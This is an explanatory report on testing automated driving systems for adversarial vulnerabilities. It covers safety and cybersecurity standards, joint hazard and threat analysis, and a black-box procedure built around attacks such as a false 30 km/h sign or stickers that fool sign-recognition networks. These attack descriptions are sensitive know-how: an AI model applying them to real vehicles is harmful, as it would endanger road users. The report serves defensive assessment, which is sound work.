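# Security-informed safety for automated driving: black-box testing for adversarial vulnerabilities before deployment

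## Automated driving, safety and security: the concepts needed

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. An ADS with sound parts and correct code can still be unsafe, because anyone who can reach the road can change what its sensors pick up. Security-informed safety is safety engineering that treats deliberate attacks as a possible cause of harm. Black-box testing is one way to look for the weaknesses that such attacks exploit. The tester uses only the system's inputs and outputs and cannot see its code, trained model or internal signals.

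### From sensor data to motion

The traditional ADS is a chain of separate programs. Suppose a pedestrian steps off a kerb. Cameras record her image, lidar measures her distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves and also measures her relative speed. Perception software, mostly neural networks, turns these data into a list of objects, with an entry such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, on the right". Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next, to identify them as the same pedestrian and work out her direction. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning computes a path and speed that keep clear of her, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second.

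Middleware is the software between the sensors and these programs. It routes the data and sets the order in which tasks run. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) highlights middleware because the usual "sense, plan, act" diagram omits it, even though attackers can target it. Middleware also has to meet deadlines. Some are hard deadlines, meaning that a miss can be catastrophic, so a correct answer that arrives late may be as bad as a wrong one.

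Errors in one stage carry through to the later ones. If perception labels the pedestrian as a post, prediction forecasts no movement for her and the planner leaves no room for any, even though both stages work correctly on the input they receive. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists this propagation of errors among the main weaknesses of the modular design. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

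End-to-end systems are meant to address both problems. In the simplest kind, one trained model maps raw sensor data directly to a trajectory. Others can keep some of the stages, since *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* counts a system as end-to-end if its parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour. Some recent designs add a language model, either as part of a single model that perceives, reasons and plans, or as a slower reasoner alongside a fast planner that does the driving.

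The change matters most to an assessor after a failure. In a modular system, an engineer can check the object list and see, for example, that it omitted a pedestrian who was in the road. An end-to-end model may have no such list, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes that models without a language component offer no principled way of inspecting their reasoning. A tester who sees only the scene and the car's movements can test both designs in the same way, but will find it harder to explain a failure in the end-to-end model.

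### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, according to the roles of the human and the system. At Level 0, a person does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature handles steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, and the person in the seat need not watch the road but must take over on request. Systems at this level and above are called automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions.

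An automation level applies to the feature in use, so it can change during a trip. It describes how driving is meant to be divided between the human and the system. A Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system, so the level is not a safety rating.

A feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The limits of an ODD can be unclear. A motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may get through a short faded stretch by using its digital map or following the car in front, and ask the human to take over if the lines stay faint. An attack will often take place well inside the ODD. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it, on a dry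 street at noon, may break none of the conditions the maker specified.

When an ADS cannot continue, because something has failed or the car is leaving its ODD, a fallback begins. At Level 3 the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At 100 km/h a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds. At Levels 4 and 5 the system itself must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane or, if it can, pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help. The UN rules of 2026 call this state a "mitigated risk condition". The rules count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). In draft guidance on the GlobalAutoRegs website, the manoeuvre ends with the car fully stopped and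 the parking brake on.

All of this protection depends on the system detecting the failure. Software can catch the error from a dead camera, but a network that mislabels a stop sign with high confidence may produce no error. In that case, the system issues no request and starts no fallback, and the car keeps driving.

### Faults, limits and attacks

A hazard is a state of the vehicle, such as braking hard for no reason, that can lead to harm in some traffic situation. It can arise from a malfunction, a performance limit or an attack, and different engineering standards deal with each of these causes.

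In a malfunction, something stops working as designed. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car whose radar fails, so that it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The system slows the car and prompts the human to take over.

A performance limit involves no fault. In Taiwan in 2020, a car with automated features drove into a truck lying overturned on a motorway. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reports preliminary studies suggesting that the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene, and that the radar's resolution may have been too low to place the truck in the car's lane. If so, every component worked as built, but the design could not handle that scene.

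An attack is a deliberate action by an adversary. In 2019, for example, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, misled the lane detection of a commercial driver-assistance system so that the car steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. A threat is a possible attack that no one has yet carried out.

The same hazard can result from an accidental fault or a deliberate attack. TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project on the assurance of autonomous vehicles, examined a modified Yamaha golf cart. Its analysts recorded "no image from camera" as a deviation with two causes, hardware failure and tampering with the lens. Either could make the cart stop when it should not. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the project's published notes, concludes that safety and security specialists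 should analyse such a vehicle together. For the camera, the analysts recommended one check that the feed is alive and another of the image's quality, which is more likely to catch a smeared lens.

### Why attacks defeat the usual arithmetic

Much safety engineering rests on redundancy. Say that the camera channel misses an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters and the lidar channel does so equally often (the figures are only an illustration). The chance that both miss it is

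P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the chance that the lidar misses the obstacle given that the camera has missed it. If the two channels fail independently, P(B | A) is simply P(B), and the product is one in 100 million. An attacker who finds an object that defeats both sensors pushes P(B | A) close to 1, and the second channel then adds almost nothing. P(A) changes its meaning too. It was a property of the equipment, which engineers could measure on a test bench; now it depends on whether somebody wants to cause the failure.

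Attackers also choose when to strike, whereas a random fault can occur on an empty road or in heavy traffic, and a risk estimate averages over the two. The TIGARS analysts found that false data sent to the golf cart's planner could trigger the emergency brake when the attacker chose, for instance in the middle of a junction. A sign that fools one copy of a neural network will also probably fool other copies in similar conditions, because they share the same weakness, whereas a worn part in one car is little evidence of wear in another.

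Independence was a doubtful assumption even without attackers. TIGARS advises engineers to measure how far failures coincide, and one of its experiments shows that retraining can change which inputs a network gets wrong. The researchers retrained a neural network that classifies computer-network sessions as clean or attacks. Accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions, under half a per cent, that it had previously classified correctly. Similarly, if a vehicle's camera network correctly handled cases that the lidar missed, an update that raised the camera network's average accuracy could make it fail in those cases too. The project did not test this on a vehicle.

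### Adversarial examples

The attacks that concern perception most directly use adversarial examples. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, let f be the trained model, and let y be the correct output, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an input x + d for which

f(x + d) ≠ y, with d small or physically plausible,

although the correct answer is still y. The condition on d does the work in this definition. Without it, replacing a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a tree would count. In research on digital images, "small" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε, often too little for a person to notice. On the road an attacker cannot edit pixels one by one, and a person may notice the change without seeing any harm in it. There d is whatever difference a sticker, a patch of paint or a projected image makes to the picture, and it has to keep working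 as the car approaches and the light changes.

JRC researchers carried out an attack of this type by putting a sticker on a stop sign. A traffic-sign recognition system classified the sign as "end of speed limit", although a human driver would still have stopped.

For a system that outputs a trajectory, the tester has to define "≠ y" in advance by saying how large a deviation counts as wrong, since many trajectories are acceptable and no two are exactly equal. Even a plainly wrong label is only a weakness in a component, which may or may not put the car in a dangerous state. Curran and colleagues complain that studies of sensor attacks rarely establish whether the attack makes the vehicle do anything dangerous.

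Adversarial examples are one of several kinds of attack. An attacker can also inject false signals directly into a sensor, for example by aiming a laser at a lidar unit, or hack the car's computers. Data poisoning corrupts the training data, so the model already contains the weakness when it is installed in the car.

### Who can see inside

White-box access means a full view of the code, the model and the internal signals. A tester with this access can calculate which small change to the input moves the output furthest in the wrong direction. With black-box access, the tester has to find such a change by trial and error. Grey-box access gives the tester partial inside knowledge, such as the design documents or a live read-out of the object list. Authors define these terms differently, so a test report should state exactly what the testers could see.

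The 2019 attack on lane detection had black-box access to the car's neural networks but grey-box access to the vehicle as a whole. The JRC observes that such attacks require access to a model's outputs but no knowledge of its inner design. In this case, the attackers had to get into the car's computer system to read those outputs. A laboratory that observes the car from the roadside has less information.

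Contracts and laws decide who gets what. The usual pattern is roughly as follows.

| Party | Usual access |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maker | White-box for its own software; often grey-box for components that it buys in |
| Supplier | White-box for its own component; little view of the rest of the car |
| Approval authority | Black-box tests, plus documents from the maker, which together amount to a limited grey-box view |
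| Independent laboratory | Black-box, on a car that it buys or borrows; more only if the maker agrees |
| Attacker | Black-box to begin with; grey-box or white-box after reverse engineering, theft or help from an insider |

The last row gives reason for concern about the two above it. The TIGARS analysts assumed an adversary with expert knowledge of the system, because anyone can buy the car once it is on sale, take it apart and use it as a test bed. An attacker may therefore know more than the laboratory and can search for longer. If a black-box test finds a weakness, other outsiders can find it too, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence of what a better-informed adversary could achieve.

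### Where security-informed safety comes from

The approach goes back to work at City University London and Adelard, a safety consultancy. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) observed that safety and security had grown up as separate disciplines, with safety protecting the surroundings from the system and security protecting the system from its surroundings. Engineers had kept them apart by assuming that safety systems ran on special-purpose equipment with no outside connection, but the paper argued that by 2013 this separation was often a myth.

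Their central claim is that taking attackers into account leaves the hazards unchanged but alters the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident, because the analyst no longer assumes a "benevolent threat model".

They worked this out using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their example was a simple device, such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. Its case divides into a claim that the device is satisfactory now and a claim that it will stay so. Both claims have to cover more once attackers are considered. The description of the environment has to state who might attack and with what resources. The claim about the future has to cover malicious events as well as worn parts, and allow for protection weakening as attackers improve, which may shorten the equipment's working life. The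 claim that the supply chain delivers the same device that the evaluators examined is easy to overlook in an ordinary case, but it becomes critical when attacks are possible. Confidentiality also matters, since leaked design details can help somebody prepare an attack. The evidence itself has to be questioned, because a compromised software tool could leave out its own findings.

Adelard brought the idea to the car industry with PAS 11281, a code of practice that the British standards body BSI published in 2018. It covers vehicles, roadside equipment, repair shops and digital services. Stroud explains in *PAS 11281* that the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity sets out how to manage risk in general, while the code gives specific advice on security controls and deals only with threats to safety. BSI released the current edition, *Connected automotive ecosystems*, on 7 April 2026.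 It covers physical and digital attacks, as well as weaknesses that look minor in one system but spread through others that depend on it.

TIGARS ran a limited trial of the 2018 edition on its golf cart, a research vehicle whose developers had so far done only preliminary work on security. The project applied one step of a seven-step risk assessment. The TIGARS notes still predict that industry will find the code challenging. Adelard contributed to the 2013 paper, the code and the trial, so the trial is not an independent check on the method.

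All three rest on the same argument. A safety case for an automated car concerns driving on public roads, where strangers can reach the signs, the lane markings and the sensors. If a stranger could do something that creates a hazard, the car is safe only if nobody does it or the car withstands it. A case that never mentions attacks relies on one of these conditions without stating it or giving evidence for it. The TIGARS notes call such a case "incomplete and unconvincing". The UK's National Protective Security Authority uses the same sentence in *Security-informed safety* (2023), which shows that the view has official backing but adds no second argument.

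A manufacturer may have good reason to give such attacks little weight if they rarely happen. The JRC acknowledges that they may be hard to carry out, and the successful attacks on commercial vehicles that it mentions took place in controlled settings. But the claim that such attacks are rare could be false or become outdated, so it belongs in the safety case, where an assessor can examine it.

The maker might instead keep security in a separate file, with its own team. This is sensible for some issues, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud divide the claim "safe and secure" into issues of safety only, security only and both. But where an issue involves both, each file can look complete even though nobody has examined the conflicts between safety and security. For example, a new security control can interfere with a function that must always be available, and a security finding can undercut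 the safety team's claim that the camera and lidar back each other up.

No one has settled how much evidence is enough. British safety practice is to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, which for a part that wears out means comparing its failure rate with the cost of lowering it. Attackers have no such rate, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud expected that demonstrating that security risks had been reduced this far would be "problematical". Seven years later, the TIGARS team still found that many of the decisions rested on expert judgement.

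## Deciding what to test: joint analysis of hazards and threats

Joint analysis starts from hazards because the list of hazards is much shorter than the list of possible attacks. A test team could never finish listing attacks, since each has many variants and researchers keep finding new ones. Most dangerous behaviour by a car is some version of braking without cause, failing to brake, leaving its lane, driving at the wrong speed or failing to hand over control. The team works out which deliberate actions could cause each hazard, ranks them by the harm they could do and how easily somebody could carry them out, and tests the highest-ranked ones.

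Suppose a car with a Level 3 motorway feature is travelling at 120 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads. Somebody has put up a false 30 km/h sign beside the road. The team has to decide whether to test this scenario and, if so, what to measure.

### Hazard analysis under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means protection against malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) contains the standard's hazard analysis, which covers malfunctioning behaviour but excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system works when nothing has gone wrong.

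Engineers list the ways each vehicle function could fail. *SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) uses eight prompts for this: no, unintended, too early, too late, less, more, inverted and intermittent. For the function "keep to the speed limit", "less" suggests a car that crawls along a fast road, and "unintended" suggests one that brakes for no reason. The engineers then place each failure in a traffic situation and give it three ratings.

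- Severity (S0 to S3) is how serious the injuries could be. S3 includes deaths.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10% of operating time, and E3 means 1% to 10%.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% of them could.

Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. The standard sets this out as a table, but if no rating is zero, simple addition gives the same answer:

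S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

If the total is below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Wolschke and colleagues rate a roadworks warning that never reaches an automated car. Workers could die (S3), the situation is fairly common (E3), and the driver is not supposed to be watching the road (C3), so the total is 9, which corresponds to level C.

For the car on the motorway, the hazard is hard braking from 120 to 30 km/h with traffic behind. In this example, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and another car follows one second, or 33 metres, behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 23 km/h. If the second driver was looking away and takes 3 seconds to react, the difference is 54 km/h. The team might choose S3 and C3, and E3 if traffic follows this closely for a few per cent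 of the time, which again gives level C. If the car slowed gently instead, the driver behind could easily brake harder than it did, controllability might improve to C1, and the level would fall to A. The rating depends heavily on how the car brakes, which a tester can measure from outside.

The analysis produces a safety goal, or top-level requirement, for each hazard. Here the goal could be "do not brake hard in moving traffic without cause".

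### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

The security counterpart is ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), co-published with SAE International as ISO/SAE 21434. Its analysis starts with a damage scenario, a harmful consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. A threat scenario is a possible cause of that damage, in which somebody compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an asset, such as a message or a control unit. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that would bring about the threat scenario, and attack feasibility is how easy those actions are. Risk combines feasibility with impact, the size of the damage.

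*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) applies a draft of the standard to a headlamp system. In one damage scenario, the headlamps go out during night driving. An expert attacker causes this by breaking into the navigation computer through its mobile connection and sending a false "lamp off" signal, which the car's internal network passes on. Analysts rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs. The break-in takes an expert 14 days, but it needs only standard equipment and public information, so feasibility is still high. The safety impact is major, and the resulting risk is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper describes these values as samples only. The standard lets a company omit much of the development and validation work for threats with a risk of 1.

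In the motorway case, the damage scenario is a rear-end collision after the car brakes for a limit that does not exist. The asset is the speed limit that the car uses, and the threat is a loss of its integrity. Several attack paths lead there. If the safety impact is severe, a team might rank them like this:

| Attack path | What the attacker needs | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a printed 30 km/h sign beside the road | A printer and a few minutes at the roadside | High | 5 |
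| Put a sticker on a genuine sign so that the network misreads it | Expertise, and a similar car or network to practise on | Medium | 4 |
| Send a forged speed limit by radio | Expertise, special equipment and valid credentials | Low | 3 |
| Change the map on the maker's server | Several experts and long access to a protected system | Very low | 2 |

An independent laboratory can test the first two attacks in the table without the maker's help, but they are easy to leave out. The standard covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and a piece of printed metal is not one of these. An analyst who lists only computers, networks and messages as assets will find the last two attacks but miss the first two. To find those, the list also has to include what the camera captures.

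### Performance limits and AI components

The camera still works when the car meets the false sign, and the software may read the sign correctly. Because nothing in the car has failed, the case falls outside ISO 26262 and close to ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with performance limits. ISO 21448 applies at automation Levels 1 to 5 to functions that rely on sensors and algorithms to interpret the car's surroundings. Analysts using it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness. For example, a car might read a 30 km/h sign on a slip road as applying to the motorway, or mistake the speed sticker on the back of a lorry for a road sign.

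ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to the security standard, but its list of triggering conditions is a good source of attacks to test. For example, someone who learns that the car treats stickers on lorries as road signs can deliberately put one there. Security tests can also reveal safety hazards. If an artificial sign fools the car in a test, the safety team should check whether anything on ordinary roads looks similar.

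For components that use machine learning, there is also ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficient performance, and includes a causal model for tracing a wrong output to its source. It does not cover hazard and risk analysis, so a team would first establish at vehicle level that misreading a speed limit is dangerous, then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the sign-reading network, for example on its error rate and training data.

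*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning the network makes earlier validation obsolete. If a team ranked an attack low because the network had handled similar signs well, it should recheck that ranking after an update.

An assessor should record which editions the maker used, because most of these documents are being replaced. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will remain in use for years. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the group responsible, expected work on the next edition to start in 2026 and last more than three years. That edition will still exclude systems outside the vehicle. ISO marked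 ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered a project for the first part of a new series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*.

### Where the analyses fail to meet

Exposure causes the most trouble. Because it is a frequency, it lowers the rating of a failure that is dangerous only in rare situations, even though an attacker can wait for such a situation. For example, a failure with S3 and C3 that is dangerous only in very unusual traffic has an exposure of E1, which gives a total of 7 and level A. If an attacker can recognise that traffic and strike at that moment, the appropriate exposure value is E4, which raises the level to D.

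ISO/SAE 21434 has no exposure rating, but the description of the damage can contain the same assumption. Dantas and colleagues consider a second attack on the headlamps, which floods the network so that the driver cannot switch them on. They rate its safety impact as only moderate because they assume that it happens in the morning, although an attacker could do it at night. This rating is part of the reason the risk is 2.

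For deliberate causes, a team can set exposure to its maximum. Every hazard rated S3 and C3 then ends up at level D, so the team has to rank these hazards by attack feasibility instead. That seems right, because feasibility includes the attacker's window of opportunity. How much choice the attacker has also depends on the method. A person with a projector on a bridge can pick a car with a lorry close behind it. Someone who puts up a fixed sign cannot choose the moment, but the sign stays there all day and every car of that model using the road passes it.

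Protective measures can also conflict with each other. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses* (Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević) gives the example of encryption, which delays messages and may push them past a safety deadline. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 3.3 metres in a tenth of a second. ISO 26262 gives each safety goal a fault-tolerant time interval, the longest that the system may take to react before the hazard develops, and any security check that the reaction depends on has to fit within it. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication between their security and safety specialists, but mentions conflicting requirements only as an example of what they might discuss. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that someone looked for conflicts and resolved them.

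An attacker may want the car to stop, for example to block a road or trap a passenger, and on a motorway the stop itself may be dangerous. Safety engineers often treat shutting down as the safe response to a fault, and a team that applies this assumption unchanged to attacks will record "the car detected a problem and stopped" as a pass. Wolschke and colleagues describe an attack that sends a flood of messages to the unit that receives roadworks warnings, and they list "shutdown of service" as the criterion for the attacker's success.

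### Ways of joining the analyses

A company can keep its two analyses and cross-check them, as Wolschke and colleagues describe. Security specialists collect the damage scenarios that seem relevant to safety and compare them with the safety team's hazardous events. When the two match, the safety team's catalogue of driving situations helps make the damage scenario more precise. A damage scenario with no match usually has a purely malicious origin that the hazard analysis could not have captured.

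Researchers have proposed many methods that combine safety and security analysis more closely. Lisova and colleagues searched four databases for methods published from 2012 to 2017, and 33 papers out of 13,711 results met their criteria. Fourteen consider security only for its effect on safety, 19 aim for a system that is both safe and secure, and none considers only how safety affects security. Twenty-six of the methods analyse safety and security together, while the other seven analyse them separately and then reconcile the results. Separate analyses are easier to introduce, but reconciling them may take several rounds. Joint analyses avoid this but are more complex, and Lisova and colleagues question whether they find hazards and vulnerabilities as well as the specialist methods do.

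The evidence does not show which method is best. The reviewers found only one empirical study. Of the other papers, 15 contain a case study, 12 an example and five only a sketch. They also found that the methods neglect software updates, although security depends on frequent updates and each one may affect safety. The search ended in 2017, so later methods may do better. For now, a test team can reasonably choose a method by how useful its output is for designing tests.

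In security-aware hazard analysis (SAHARA), engineers carry out the ISO 26262 hazard analysis and, independently, a threat analysis using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They then rank the threats by rating them in a similar way to hazards and giving each a security level. SAHARA fits easily into a car maker's existing process but does not describe how to carry out an attack.

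STPA-Sec starts from the commands a system gives rather than from its components. A team of security, operations and subject specialists lists these commands and considers when each would be unsafe. For example, "reduce speed to 30" is unsafe when the real limit is 120 and traffic is close behind. The team then looks for what could make the system give that command, such as a false sign, an outdated map, a forged message or a sticker on a lorry. The resulting list includes both accidental and deliberate causes, and an outside team can draw up much of it without seeing any code. Lisova and colleagues note that the method doesn't cover confidentiality, and that later researchers found its guidance on deliberate causes unclear.

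Combined attack and fault trees show which events must coincide. The hazard is at the top, with the failures and attacks that could lead to it below, joined by "and" and "or". A cut set is a group of events that together produce the hazard, and it is minimal if the hazard disappears when any one of them is taken away. Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues, in *From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing*, apply this to an emergency braking system that compares camera and radar data. Their software calculates a minimal cut set with two members, manipulated camera data and incorrect radar data:

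no emergency braking = camera manipulated AND radar wrong.

A tester can try to refute this prediction by manipulating the camera data alone. If the car then fails to brake, the comparison between the sensors is not working. That could well happen, because the published model requires braking when the two sensors agree but does not specify what happens when they disagree. For a cut set of n events, n tests are enough, each leaving out one event, provided that extra failures never make the car safer.

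The white paper advises engineers to make minimal cut sets as large as possible. For attacks, the size of a cut set can be misleading because one object can fool both sensors, so the tree should show such an object as a single event. The example is only a demonstration and reports no failures in a real product. It was written jointly with dSPACE, which sells the simulation tools it uses. The example is useful to an outside tester because the team built its model from a published reference architecture, without knowing how any real system worked inside. Running the tests required more access, however, because the software altered the signals between components.

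### SaSeVAL: from safety goals to attack tests

SaSeVAL, a four-step method by Wolschke and colleagues, comes closest to what a black-box team needs because it produces descriptions of attacks that a tester can carry out.

1. Build a threat library. The team collects driving scenarios, identifies the assets and threats in each, sorts the threats by STRIDE type and links each type to kinds of attack. Tampering, for example, leads to injected or corrupted messages.
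2. Identify the safety concerns. These are the safety goals from the hazard analysis, with their integrity levels.
3. Describe the attacks. For each combination of safety goal and attack type, the team writes down how the attack could violate the goal, the situation in which it begins, the defences to expect, and what would count as success or failure.
4. Implement the attacks once the system and the test equipment exist. The paper leaves this step out.

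The team also checks for gaps by going through the threat library. For every threat that no description covers, it either adds an attack or writes down why the threat doesn't apply.

In the first use case, a roadside unit warns an automated car of roadworks so that the car can return control to the driver in time. The researchers rated 29 combinations of function and failure: two at level D, seven at C, three at B and seven at A. The rest needed no level or didn't apply. From these ratings they derived six safety goals and 23 attack descriptions. One attack replays genuine warnings from another location. Encryption and authentication do not stop this, because the messages are authentic. The second use case is an app that locks and unlocks a car by Bluetooth. For this, the researchers made 20 ratings and derived four safety goals, 27 attacks relevant to safety and two relevant to privacy.

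These are counts of test ideas. Nobody had run the attacks when the paper appeared, so it has no evidence that they work or that SaSeVAL finds more than an experienced tester would. The paper says that the method makes security testing complete, which can only mean complete with respect to the threat library. Both use cases are about digital messages, so a library built from them would include forged speed-limit messages but no attacks that use printed signs, even though one of the six safety goals, "Communicate Speed Limits safely", is rated level D. A team that tests perception has to add the physical attacks itself.

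SaSeVAL also has the problem with exposure, because it justifies the amount of testing by the integrity level, which drops when a situation is rare. A team can correct for this by ranking attacks on severity, controllability and feasibility.

### A test objective for the false sign

The motorway case fits the SaSeVAL template once the printed sign is added to the library. The thresholds are examples, and a team would have to justify and finalize them before the test.

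| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | Do not brake hard in moving traffic without cause |
| Attack | A printed 30 km/h sign beside a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h |
| Precondition | ADS switched on, 120 km/h, daylight, dry road, another vehicle one second behind |
| Expected defence | The car compares the sign with its map and with the speed of the traffic around it |
| Attack succeeds | The car brakes harder than 3 m/s², drops below 80 km/h or stops in its lane |
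| Attack fails | The car keeps its speed, or slows gently and asks the person to take over |

The test objective is therefore to find out whether a false 30 km/h sign makes the car brake harder than 3 m/s², drop below 80 km/h or stop in its lane while traffic is close behind. A tester can observe all of this without access to the car's software.

A maker could also state how difficult the attack should be by setting a targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility rating that an attack should have once the defences are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, says customers and suppliers can use it to agree on the strength of a defence. If the target is "low" and a person with a printer succeeds at the first attempt, the defence has not met the target. Wooderson expected the specification, PAS 8475, to be published in early 2026, but it was still a draft in July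 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2026). A companion report, TR 8477, is to give guidance on testing, for which Wooderson considers the requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 "very high-level".

If the attack fails, Wolschke and colleagues advise finding out why. The car may have compared the sign with its map, in which case the attacker will try a stretch of road where the map is out of date. Or the camera may have missed the sign, and a larger one would work.

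The team also needs a test run with a genuine sign. Roadworks often have temporary speed limits that are not yet on the map, and a car that rejects every limit that isn't on its map will pass the attack test but drive past the workers at 120 km/h.

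## A four-step procedure for independent black-box assessment

The test objective for the false sign covers one attack in one traffic situation. A laboratory assessing a whole car must consider dozens of attacks, each of which may be harmless in some traffic situations and deadly in others. *Black-Box Testing for Security-Informed Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2021) outlines a method for organising this work, intended for an independent organisation that wants to compare cars from several makers. The fullest description of the steps is in *Assessment of cybersecurity-informed safety*, a catalogue entry from VALU3S, a European research project on testing automated systems.

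| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign the ADS to a feature class | The maker's description of the feature, its ODD and its sensors | A class, a speed range and a list of sensors to attack |
| 2. Attack the car on a test track | A test suite that fits the class and the sensors | A timed record of each reaction, with an unattacked run for comparison |
| 3. Co-simulate the reactions with traffic | A model of each reaction, and traffic scenarios that are critical for the class | The combinations that endanger somebody |
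| 4. Evaluate coverage and the safety criterion | The results, and a list of everything tried | A verdict, or further tests |

The 2021 paper adds a final product, a small set of physical certification tests that the laboratory picks with the help of the simulations.

### Recording attacks separately from traffic

Testing every attack in every traffic situation on a track would take too long. With 30 attacks and 200 traffic situations, running each of the 6,000 combinations once would take 2,000 hours at 20 minutes a run. It would also be dangerous, because the car hits something in the most informative runs.

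The method avoids this by recording the attacks first and adding the traffic later. The tester carries out the 30 attacks on an otherwise empty track, perhaps ten times each, which takes 100 hours. The tester then simulates each recorded reaction in each traffic situation. This still covers all 6,000 combinations, but simulated runs are cheap and put nobody at risk. Fewer runs may be needed, because different attacks can produce the same reaction. If the 30 attacks cause only six distinct reactions, 1,200 simulated runs are enough.

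The saving depends on an assumption. Writing r for the car's reaction, the split is exact only if

r(attack, traffic) = r(attack),

which means that the car reacts to an attack in the same way whatever is around it. This will sometimes be false. A car with a blinded camera might hold its speed on an empty road, but slow down with the vehicle ahead if its radar still detects one. Wolschke and colleagues observe that the impact of an attack depends on the threat, the countermeasures and the traffic situation, and a countermeasure may itself work differently in different traffic.

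A tester can partly allow for this by recording each attack in a few settings that give the car's sensors different input, such as an empty road, one with a vehicle ahead and one with a vehicle close behind. In this example, that raises the track time to 300 hours. The tester should also repeat the worst simulated combinations on the track, with soft dummy vehicles in place of real ones.

### Choosing the feature class

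A feature class is a type of driving function that several makers offer. VALU3S gives the example of automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed. A laboratory can write one test suite for a class, apply it to many cars and compare the results.

The tester works from the owner's manual, the maker's statement of the ODD and an inspection of the sensors. The main choice is how broad to make the class. "Motorway driving" would include cars that change lanes and cars that cannot, so some of the tests would fit only part of the class. Tests for "lane keeping up to 60 km/h with one camera and one radar" would fit the class well, but it might have only one member.

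Cars in the same class can have very different ODDs. Zenzic's *ALKS*, a framework from a British organisation that promotes self-driving transport, therefore makes a lane keeping system's safety rating depend on its ODD. For example, suppose two cars both respond to an attack by continuing at the same speed for 1.2 seconds and then braking at 4 m/s². A car travelling at 60 km/h stops in 55 metres, and one travelling at 100 km/h stops in 130 metres. If the tester compares the cars at their top speeds, the slower one looks much safer, although it is no better at resisting attacks. The lower speed is still a benefit on the road, so a report should give results both at a common speed and at each car's maximum.

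Advertising is a poor basis for the classification, since a feature with "pilot" in its name may be only Level 2. The 2021 paper presents independent evaluation as a way to bridge the gap between how makers portray their systems and how they perform. If a Level 2 feature switches itself off with a warning sound when attacked, the driver should already be watching the road. At Level 3, the same reaction would leave nobody in control of the car.

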